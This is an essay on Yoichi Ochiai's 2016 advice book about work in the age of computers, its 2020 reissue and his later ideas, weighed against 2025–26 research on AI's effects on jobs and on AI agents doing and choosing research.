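He said there that mass communication and modern education had worked better in Japan than in any other country. The state was built for a population that would keep growing, and a large crowd is easier to lead when its members are alike, so the country gave everyone the same information and schooling. This worked while the economy grew. Now that the population was going to shrink, Japan would have to change its policies, economic plans, schools and infrastructure, and stop making people uniform. He also expected the difference between cities and the regions to grow, so that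 a business that worked in one would be even less likely to work in the other.

The account fits well with Ochiai's view of mass media in "The Century of Magic". But a shrinking population is a weak reason to give up uniform training, because a hospital that is short of nurses has a greater need for nurses who can fill in for one another. Computers are a better reason, because if they can cheaply retrieve what every pupil has learned, employers have little incentive to pay extra for someone who has only learned it.

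Even so, "useless" is too strong a word for studied knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about a subject has trouble knowing what to search for or whether a search result is right. Ochiai's own laser pictures depended on optics and plasma physics, which people have to study however original they are, so a reader who wants to cast magic still has a lot to learn. He can reasonably claim, though, that people will no longer earn a living just by knowing what everybody else knows.

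### The hentai and the genius

The third chapter is titled "Not a 'genius', a 'hentai'" (「天才」ではない、「変態」だ). *Hentai* ordinarily means a pervert, but Japanese speakers also use it, half in admiration, for someone absorbed in a subject well beyond what other people consider normal. The communications ministry had selected Ochiai himself under its scheme for "strange people".

This preference makes sense given the argument about schooling. People usually recognise a genius by comparison, as the pupil with the highest marks or the youngest professor in the faculty. That requires a common scale, which is easiest to set up for things that many people learn. An obsessive may not be on any scale, because she has spent years on a problem that hardly anyone else thought worth the trouble. She therefore has few competitors, and there may be little data on the problem.

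It also partly answers the objection that advice to be rare cannot work for everyone. If a thousand students sit the same examination, only ten can finish in the top ten, however hard they all work, so telling everyone to be a genius is self-defeating. Telling everyone to be a hentai doesn't have this problem, because a thousand students who take up a thousand different subjects could in principle each be the best at something.

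The next difficulty is demand, because rarity raises the price of a skill only if somebody wants to buy it. A student might become the country's leading authority on the sound of temple bells and find that only two people a year want to hire one. There are certainly fewer unusual specialisms that people will pay for than there are young people in Japan. Readers may also choose less independently than the advice requires. Someone told by a famous technologist in 2016 to be unusual could easily have chosen virtual reality or machine learning, along with thousands of others.

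A university post or a patient family can support an obsessive through the years before anyone wants the result. Without that support, following the same advice is a gamble, especially for a student who has to earn money at twenty-two. The students best placed to become hentai are therefore often those who already have some security, which repeats the inequality in the prologue.

Ochiai does not seem to have expected everyone to succeed. In February he had predicted a society with an aristocracy at the top. If he still held that view in March, the book advises readers on how to reach the better side of a divide he expected to last, and their success would not change the divide itself.

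## Reception, the 2020 edition and Ochiai's later advice

Shogakukan, the publisher, called the book a long-seller when it reissued it in June 2020, but the sales page for the new edition gives no sales figure. Little is recorded about what young readers thought of the advice, or whether any of them tried to become hentai because of it. There is much more about Ochiai himself, who became famous over the same years.

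### The book and its famous author

The Tokyo Metropolitan Central Library displayed the 2016 book with others by Ochiai on 30 September 2017, to accompany his talk about moving beyond the modern age towards a more diverse world. The display included a newer advice book, published in March 2017, which lists 34 ways to prepare for the singularity, the point at which some people expect AI to overtake human intelligence. After that book came out, a mention of "Ochiai's advice" could refer to either one.

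The librarians' handout also lists fifteen magazine pieces by or about Ochiai from April 2016 to May 2017. They appeared in business weeklies, general news magazines and an advertising trade magazine, among others. Three were in *Sapio*, which the book's publisher, Shogakukan, also published. The longest, at 18 pages, appeared in *子どもの文化* ("Children's Culture") in the summer of 2016, a few months after the book. People who work with children were apparently interested in him early on, though they may not have read the book or agreed with it.

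Ochiai reached far more people through television. *Weekly Playboy*, which printed lectures from his university course in early 2017, wrote that he had become widely known partly through variety shows, where his extreme love of gummy sweets attracted attention. It added that his research and his vision of digital nature were hard to fit into a television slot, and that the public still knew little about them.

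His bestseller was also a different book, *日本再興戦略* ("Japan Revival Strategy"), which Gentosha published in January 2018. Its editor, Kosuke Minowa, visited Ochiai's class at Tsukuba later that year, and *Weekly Playboy* printed their conversation. Minowa said that he had no special ability, but that he could get Ochiai to talk when most people could not, and he sold the result. This seems to conflict with the 2016 advice, since Minowa's advantage came from the people he knew rather than anything he had mastered.

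### Work Style 5.0

The pocket edition went on sale on 3 June 2020, nine days after Japan lifted its first state of emergency over the coronavirus. The old title became the subtitle. The "5.0" in the new title presumably alludes to Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name for the society that is supposed to follow the hunting, farming, industrial and information societies.

Ochiai wrote a new preface, whose title means roughly "Now is the time to share 'the future way of working'". The publicity makes a larger claim, that the virus had caused a revolution in work and changed all "social assumptions". Office workers who had just spent weeks working from home could easily have believed this, but it is harder to apply to lorry drivers, who still had to go out to work.

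The pandemic provided a good example of Ochiai's argument about magic, though the argument didn't depend on it. Within a few weeks, millions of people came to rely on video-call software that hardly any of them could explain. A side prediction he had made to Kanahara, that computers would make meetings unnecessary, was less accurate, since people used computers to hold meetings in 2020.

The 2020 edition has 205 pages, including the extra preface, according to the National Diet Library's record. That is 18 fewer than in 2016, and the pages are slightly smaller, so Ochiai can't have added much unless Shogakukan set the type much more tightly. In the catalogue summary, a question about what work people should do as AI advances has replaced the warning about lost jobs and useless knowledge.

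The prologue still asks about magic, but the 2016 edition put the person already under magic first, while the 2020 edition starts with the person who casts it. The 2020 edition calls the other person 魔法をかけられる人, someone on whom others cast magic, and drops the continuing form of the verb. The two roles now sound like futures a reader could still choose between. Ochiai may only have wanted a smoother title, but the change suits a book that its publisher was now selling less on fear.

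### Basic income or venture capital

Tanabe's *ＡＩ、ＩｏＴ時代の雇用大ミスマッチにどう対応するか* (2019) ("How to Respond to the Great Employment Mismatch in the Age of AI and IoT") contains serious criticism of Ochiai's ideas about work, but it responds to his *デジタルネイチャー* ("Digital Nature") (2018), not to the 2016 book. Tanabe begins with the competing estimates of lost jobs and concludes that the total is the wrong thing to argue about, because automation will change what people do in far more workplaces than it closes. He cites a Mitsubishi Research Institute forecast that by 2030 Japan will have a surplus of factory and office workers and a shortage of 1.7 million specialists.

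In "Digital Nature", Ochiai describes two ways of life. He calls the first "AI + BI", for basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. People in this group live inside a system that computers help to run, work short hours at simple tasks directed by a machine, and have enough to live on. He calls the second "AI + VC", for venture capital. People in this group use machines to attempt things outside the existing system, and their inventions keep it from stagnating. This is recognisably the division from the 2016 prologue, except that the people under magic now get an income.

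Tanabe thinks this is too simple. He doubts that it deals directly with inequality or an ageing population, and would like a more detailed analysis. Ochiai's scheme does seem to skip the hardest part, which is paying for a basic income. The money would most likely come from taxes on the people and companies who profit from the machines, and they would be in a good position to resist them.

Tanabe is otherwise an admirer. He finds Ochiai calm and objective on the future of work, praises his careful footnotes and knowledge of history, and prefers his tone to that of the entrepreneur Takafumi Horie, who co-wrote a book with Ochiai about the jobs of the next ten years. He adds that the same manner can make Ochiai seem arrogant, and thinks this is one reason opinion about Ochiai is so divided.

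The passages Tanabe quotes also show that Ochiai's career advice had changed. He argues that experts lose their jobs to computer scientists moving into one field after another, not to AI itself. Because knowledge quickly loses its market value and technology changes faster than people learn, he advises workers to keep several specialisms at once, as an investor holds a portfolio. The hentai of 2016 spent years on a single subject, which is risky if the market value of that knowledge can disappear in that time.

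Tanabe reads this as a strict doctrine of personal responsibility, in which anyone can begin learning at any age and nothing will change for people who don't begin now. He himself proposes more practical vocational education before people start work, retraining for employees with some arrangement for the cost and for keeping their position, and specialist jobs for retired company staff. He expects government, industry and universities to organise all this together. A nineteen-year-old can't do any of it alone, whereas Ochiai's advice to her depends on what she can manage by herself.

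### Hunting bears

Ochiai made the point more vividly in a 2018 talk about the age of "super AI". nishio's online notes summarise a report of the talk and are available in English machine translation. Ochiai compared industrial society to a farming society and white-collar workers to farmers. He told his audience to leave the world behind and hunt bears, like the matagi, the traditional hunters of northern Japan.

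Ochiai considered it stressful to work for a delayed reward, as a farmer does for a harvest months away and an office worker does when doing an assigned task for a future wage. Festivals relieve the stress, but he thought the real cure was to earn money from something you enjoy, with goals that turn up suddenly, as a bear does for a hunter. People who work this way would hunt in teams of a few, with AI as their weapon. He suggested starting with a problem of zero marginal cost, meaning that serving one more customer costs nothing, and working on it as a second job if necessary.

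Suppose a payroll clerk is tired of retyping timesheets. She and two friends spend their weekends using an AI model to write a program that reads the sheets automatically, and then sell it to other companies. Serving a thousandth customer costs them almost nothing. If nobody buys the program, she still has her salary, so in practice her steady job, the farming, supports the riskier hunting.

Ochiai came closer to admitting this in an essay dated 22 December 2025. He had just finished producing null2, a mirrored pavilion at the Osaka Expo where visitors talked with 3D avatars of themselves. He describes the matagi as members of a farming society who use their own words and follow their own beliefs when they hunt in the winter mountains. In this description they no longer have to leave the world behind, and they presumably return home in spring.

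For this idea he cites *Matagi Drive* (マタギドライヴ), his 2026 book from Planets. Its subtitle means roughly "a theory of civilisation beyond human intelligence, at the edges of digital nature", so the matagi, once a model for bored office workers, has become part of a theory of culture. Ochiai likens the hunters' separate winter world to the self-governing cultures he expects digital nature to produce. He writes that the lines between creator and user, writer and reader, or composer and DJ are blurring as people and computers make things together. His names for the result include "digital fermentation" and "techno folk craft".

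The 2016 division between those who cast the magic and those under it works less well if the users of a technology are also making things with it. Ochiai has also changed what he emphasizes about magic. He still compares modern people, with their smartphones and language models, to the first humans who used fire without knowing how it worked. But he now places the essence of magic in immediacy, such as the way a language model can produce expert knowledge at once. An engineer who understands the model gets her answer no faster than anyone else, so understanding it would not make her one of those who cast this kind of magic.

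The matagi still has much in common with the hentai. Both ignore assigned work and pursue problems that interest them, and Ochiai remains suspicious of training that makes everyone alike. He adds the small team and the emphasis on enjoyment. In the essay, he drops the threat of losing one's job and writes a lot about tea, music, programming and the joy of living. The earlier problem of demand remains, since even a very good hunter may find no bears.

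Akihiko Shirai, a virtual-reality researcher who runs an AI media company, welcomed the book. According to 現実科学ラボ's *Vol.76 白井暁彦さんレクチャー（2026/10/23開催）* (2026), an account of a public talk, he had heard about the idea from Ochiai before publication and thought it described exactly how he already lived. The host, Fujii, said the book had made him stop caring about his usual question of what reality is, because reality might just be the present.

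Shirai's own hunting ground is the old software that large Japanese companies have accumulated over some thirty years. Experienced staff use AI to analyze it and teach younger colleagues how it came to be built that way. This is a good example of a small group using a powerful tool on a problem worth money. But the older staff can do this because they know how such systems were made, and Shirai himself did similar work in his first year as a company employee. Some of the best hunters may therefore be people who spent a long time in conventional jobs.

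Shirai also described students who would find the advice much harder to follow. At vocational schools in regional cities, he meets 18- and 19-year-olds whose families told them they drew well and would become illustrators, then paid for their training. When he shows them what AI can draw, they answer that they can't change direction so easily and have no other skill. These students did choose a creative specialism. One young man told him privately that he asked ChatGPT about layout and colour, and that his classmates would "kill" him if they found out.

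### A novel from 350 million characters

On 18 September 2026 Ochiai published his first novel, *すべては計算でできている* ("Everything Is Made of Computation"). In it, a 29-year-old systems engineer talks with an AI about unfairness at work, marriage, his parents and the deaths of people he loves. In an interview with Real Sound, *1文字も書いていない？* (2026), Ochiai said that a language model wrote the whole text.

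Ochiai began by building the surrounding software that sets the model's tools, rules and repeated steps. The drafts were flat and had little literary novelty, so in February 2026 he also began training the model itself on his own writing. Around July the prose suddenly improved, and he then rebuilt the surrounding software to suit the new model. AI also handled the revisions, the afterword and the cover. He made it a rule never to change the text by hand or tell the model directly which passage to fix, because doing so would have made the title untrue.

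The training data came to 350 million characters, by his estimate as much as 4,000 paperbacks. About 20 million characters came from posts on X and 25 million from the blogging site note. He added transcripts of interviews and conversations, emails, chat logs, old diary entries from a social network, and the contents of a computer he had used as a student. The private material was the hardest to collect and, he thought, among the most important. He said that people who train a model only on their published books get something like a parody of themselves.

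He has also written about 250 academic papers, but he has said that these add no individuality however many are put in, because papers follow a set form. This is interesting because the book told readers to become specialists, and the papers are the main record of Ochiai's own specialism. By his account, they are also the part of his writing in which he is least recognisable. In the interview's headline, he says that individuality doesn't come out unless a life has some flavour. In 2016 he recommended being unusual because it would help people survive, and ten years later an unusual life is also a source of data.

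However, his evidence is his own judgment of how the writing sounds. The amount of text, as well as its being private, could have contributed to the improvement, and he did not describe a blind test in which readers compared versions.

Ochiai still casts the magic in the 2016 book's sense, since he built the machine and his readers see only the novel. Few of them could copy his method. A student with a diary and a few years of messages has the right kind of material, but at 5,000 characters a day she would need about 190 years to match his collection.

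## How the advice fits the evidence on AI and work in 2026

Economists and computer scientists who have measured AI's effect on work since 2025 have produced results that bear on three ideas connected with Ochiai's book, though they weren't testing it. The ideas are that office work is in danger before manual work, that a deep specialism protects people, and that people will go on choosing which problems to solve. Ochiai isn't equally committed to all three. The library's summary of the 2016 edition describes computers taking jobs and studied knowledge becoming useless, but doesn't specify which jobs will go first. The chapter title about the hentai supports the second idea only loosely. The third is clearest in his later talk about the matagi, who pursue their own goals with AI as a weapon.

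### Young people in office jobs

If studied knowledge loses its value, people who work with documents should suffer before people who work with their hands. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses American payroll records from the company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper first appeared in August 2025 and has since been updated.

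They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could in principle take over. The least exposed group includes a lot of manual labour, cleaning and health care. Bookkeepers, office clerks and software developers are among the more exposed. The groups roughly separate manual work from office work, although lawyers and sales managers have relatively low exposure.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89/110 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15 percent lower in the data to July 2025.

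Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4 percent, so office work as a whole has not disappeared. Young workers lost ground because firms hired fewer of them rather than because they dismissed more. Dominski and Lee likewise found no rise in unemployment to match the fall in young workers in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which suggests that fewer young people were entering these jobs.

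Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the fall. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, and part of the fall reversed that boom. Compared with the least exposed group, young people's employment in the most exposed group rose about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and then fell about 30, so the boom can't account for about 17 points of the fall.

Education is a harder problem, because the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 points to 9 when the economists allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates, or AI may hurt them by doing what they learned at college. Ochiai would presumably prefer the second explanation, but the payroll data cannot separate the two.

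The size of the effect is also uncertain. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 points in the payroll data but 2 in a large national survey. Results from the two sources are very close for professional, information and financial services, so the finding is best supported for the kind of office job a university student might want.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classifies conversations by whether the model does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where the model tends to do the task, and the relationship weakened steadily with age. The economists found no similar pattern in occupations where the model mostly helps.

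### Why Denmark looks calmer

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, an update of a study they had circulated in 2025, found almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, in late 2023 and late 2024. Each round brought about 25,000 complete responses, which they linked to official records of earnings and hours. They then calculated

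effect = (change for chatbot users) − (change for non-users)

The subtraction matters because users already earned 4 to 9 percent more than similar non-users before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours two years after its release. The work did change. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as teachers who now check whether AI wrote their pupils' homework.

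Early-career employment fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Young workers' share of jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points from about 8 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that the workplaces that encouraged chatbots account for at most about 0.14 points of that drop.

The two studies therefore disagree less about what happened to young workers than about why. But the Danish records end in December 2024, and the American gap kept widening for another year and a half.

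Brynjolfsson and colleagues' American study compares occupations, while Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study compares people and workplaces within the same occupation. If a manager hasn't introduced a chatbot but stops hiring juniors because she expects AI to do their work soon, her decision widens the gap between occupations in the American study. In the Danish study, it lowers junior hiring at the workplaces without chatbots, which hides any similar cut at the workplaces with them. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such decisions would push their estimates towards zero.

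The findings also depend a lot on which firms count as adopters. According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum identified AI adopters from job advertisements and found that these firms had cut early-career hiring by 22 percent from 2023. A firm that advertises for people with AI skills is probably more committed to AI than one that only encourages its staff to use a chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that advertisements reveal much about everyday chatbot use.

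Neither result necessarily applies to Japan. The country was short of workers long before chatbots arrived, which gives employers a reason to keep hiring. But large Japanese companies still recruit many of their staff straight from university, once a year. If they hired fewer beginners because of AI, as American firms seem to have done, students could miss their main chance to start a career. Yamamoto, the Keio economist, had already warned that change in Japan could be abrupt.

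### What a specialist knows

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that young office workers are easier to replace than older ones because new graduates mostly have codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. Older workers have more tacit knowledge, such as a sense of when a client is about to walk out, which comes from practice and is hard to write down.

To check this, the economists scored each occupation on codified and tacit knowledge. They measured codified knowledge by the formal education required, along with subjects such as mathematics and law, and tacit knowledge by the experience and on-the-job training required, along with activities such as coaching people and resolving conflicts. Employment of beginners grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those with more tacit knowledge.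 When the economists allow for the share of graduates, the result for tacit knowledge holds, but the result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant.

So studied knowledge still has value, though it may be worth less to someone applying for a first job. But the scores describe occupations, not how deeply any one person knows her subject. Someone who has spent ten years reading everything about a narrow topic has a lot of codified knowledge but perhaps little tacit knowledge. People usually gain tacit knowledge at work, and firms are now giving fewer young people the jobs where they would gain it. A hentai can instead practise without an employer, if she can afford to.

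Being able to make technology doesn't guarantee safety either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on freelancers in which demand for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent. This seems to favor people who cast the magic over copywriters, whom Nomura had listed as safer. But software development is among the occupations in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer young Americans working.

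A chatbot can also help people enter a field they don't know. Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, especially into IT support and clerical work. The earnings of users who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such movement into teaching or accountancy, which require years of education. Perhaps the chatbot supplies enough expertise for a newcomer to get by. If so, specialists in fields without entry requirements will face more competition.

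### Six hours on an 1809 letter

In 1809 Napoleon had his stepson send a coded letter to General Auguste de Marmont in Dalmatia. It contained about 1,300 characters, including numbers, Greek letters and invented signs, and the key was later lost. Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer at an American cybersecurity firm, tried to decode it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He gave the model only a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French Army journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). The model had to both transcribe the marks and break the code, jobs that different specialists normally do.

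According to Рябинина (2026), in *ИИ расшифровал послание Наполеона от 1809 года*, the model next compared the characters with the work of cryptographers who had already identified 33 of the symbols. It then tried possible words and checked them against Marmont's surviving writings. After six hours it had a readable text about the positions of French and allied troops, with the news that Austria was under attack from every side.

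Church had needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period, according to *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP in The Straits Times. He spent some evenings going over the result and then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo to verify it. Tomokiyo, a 58-year-old Japanese patent engineer, maintains an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. He comes quite close to the book's hentai, because he knows a great deal about a subject that hardly anyone else follows. He told AFP that people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September.

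The code-breakers had few human rivals, but this did not protect their skill, because a general-purpose model could be used in their field without having been built for it. Specialists still mattered. Earlier cryptographers had supplied the 33 symbols, and Church wanted Tomokiyo's opinion before he trusted the answer. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because AI has too little related material to work with, so an obsessive may be safest where records are scarce. None of this is direct evidence about jobs, since this kind of code-breaking is mostly a hobby.

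### Choosing the problem

Church picked the letter himself and told the model to work on it. People may lose that role if models become better at picking what to work on. AI safety researchers have started to measure how well models do this, partly to find out how much of their own work they could hand over.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. An agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score on each test was

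(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

so 0 meant no improvement and 1 a complete cure. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

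Another of their experiments is more informative about who should set the direction. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas made no difference to the final scores. But people had chosen all ten faults and the tests that defined success, so the agents were choosing only how to solve the problems.

*TasteVal* (2026) is a similar study, with 24 human experts and eight AI research tasks, again set by people. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best expert on each task to reach the same score.

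Models do worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, then discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the scores were far apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree 77 percent of the time. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 may have been little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests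 of AI agents.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose many of the same tasks and methods but rarely the same concrete approaches. A good hentai might fail this test too, since she works on things her colleagues ignore, and *TASTE* likewise rewards agreement with experts. *IdeaTaste* partly addresses this by having experts rate proposals without knowing who wrote them. The AI ideas that matched no human paper received the lowest ratings, so most were probably weak, although experts can undervalue a strange idea.

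All these experiments measure skill at choosing, not whether someone has a reason to choose. Church said historians leave many ciphers alone because they "have more important problems to solve", and they may well be right. A model with perfect professional judgement might also have advised him to leave the letter alone. He wanted to read it anyway, much as a matagi goes after a bear that nobody sent him to hunt, and he would still have that reason if models scored better on *TASTE*. He told AFP how satisfied and excited he was when he saw the result.

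AI's skill can still weaken the motive. Part of the pleasure for code-breakers had been the chance to be first, and one of them told Tomokiyo, "I feel useless." Anyone can now give a model a whole list of ciphers without caring about any letter on it.
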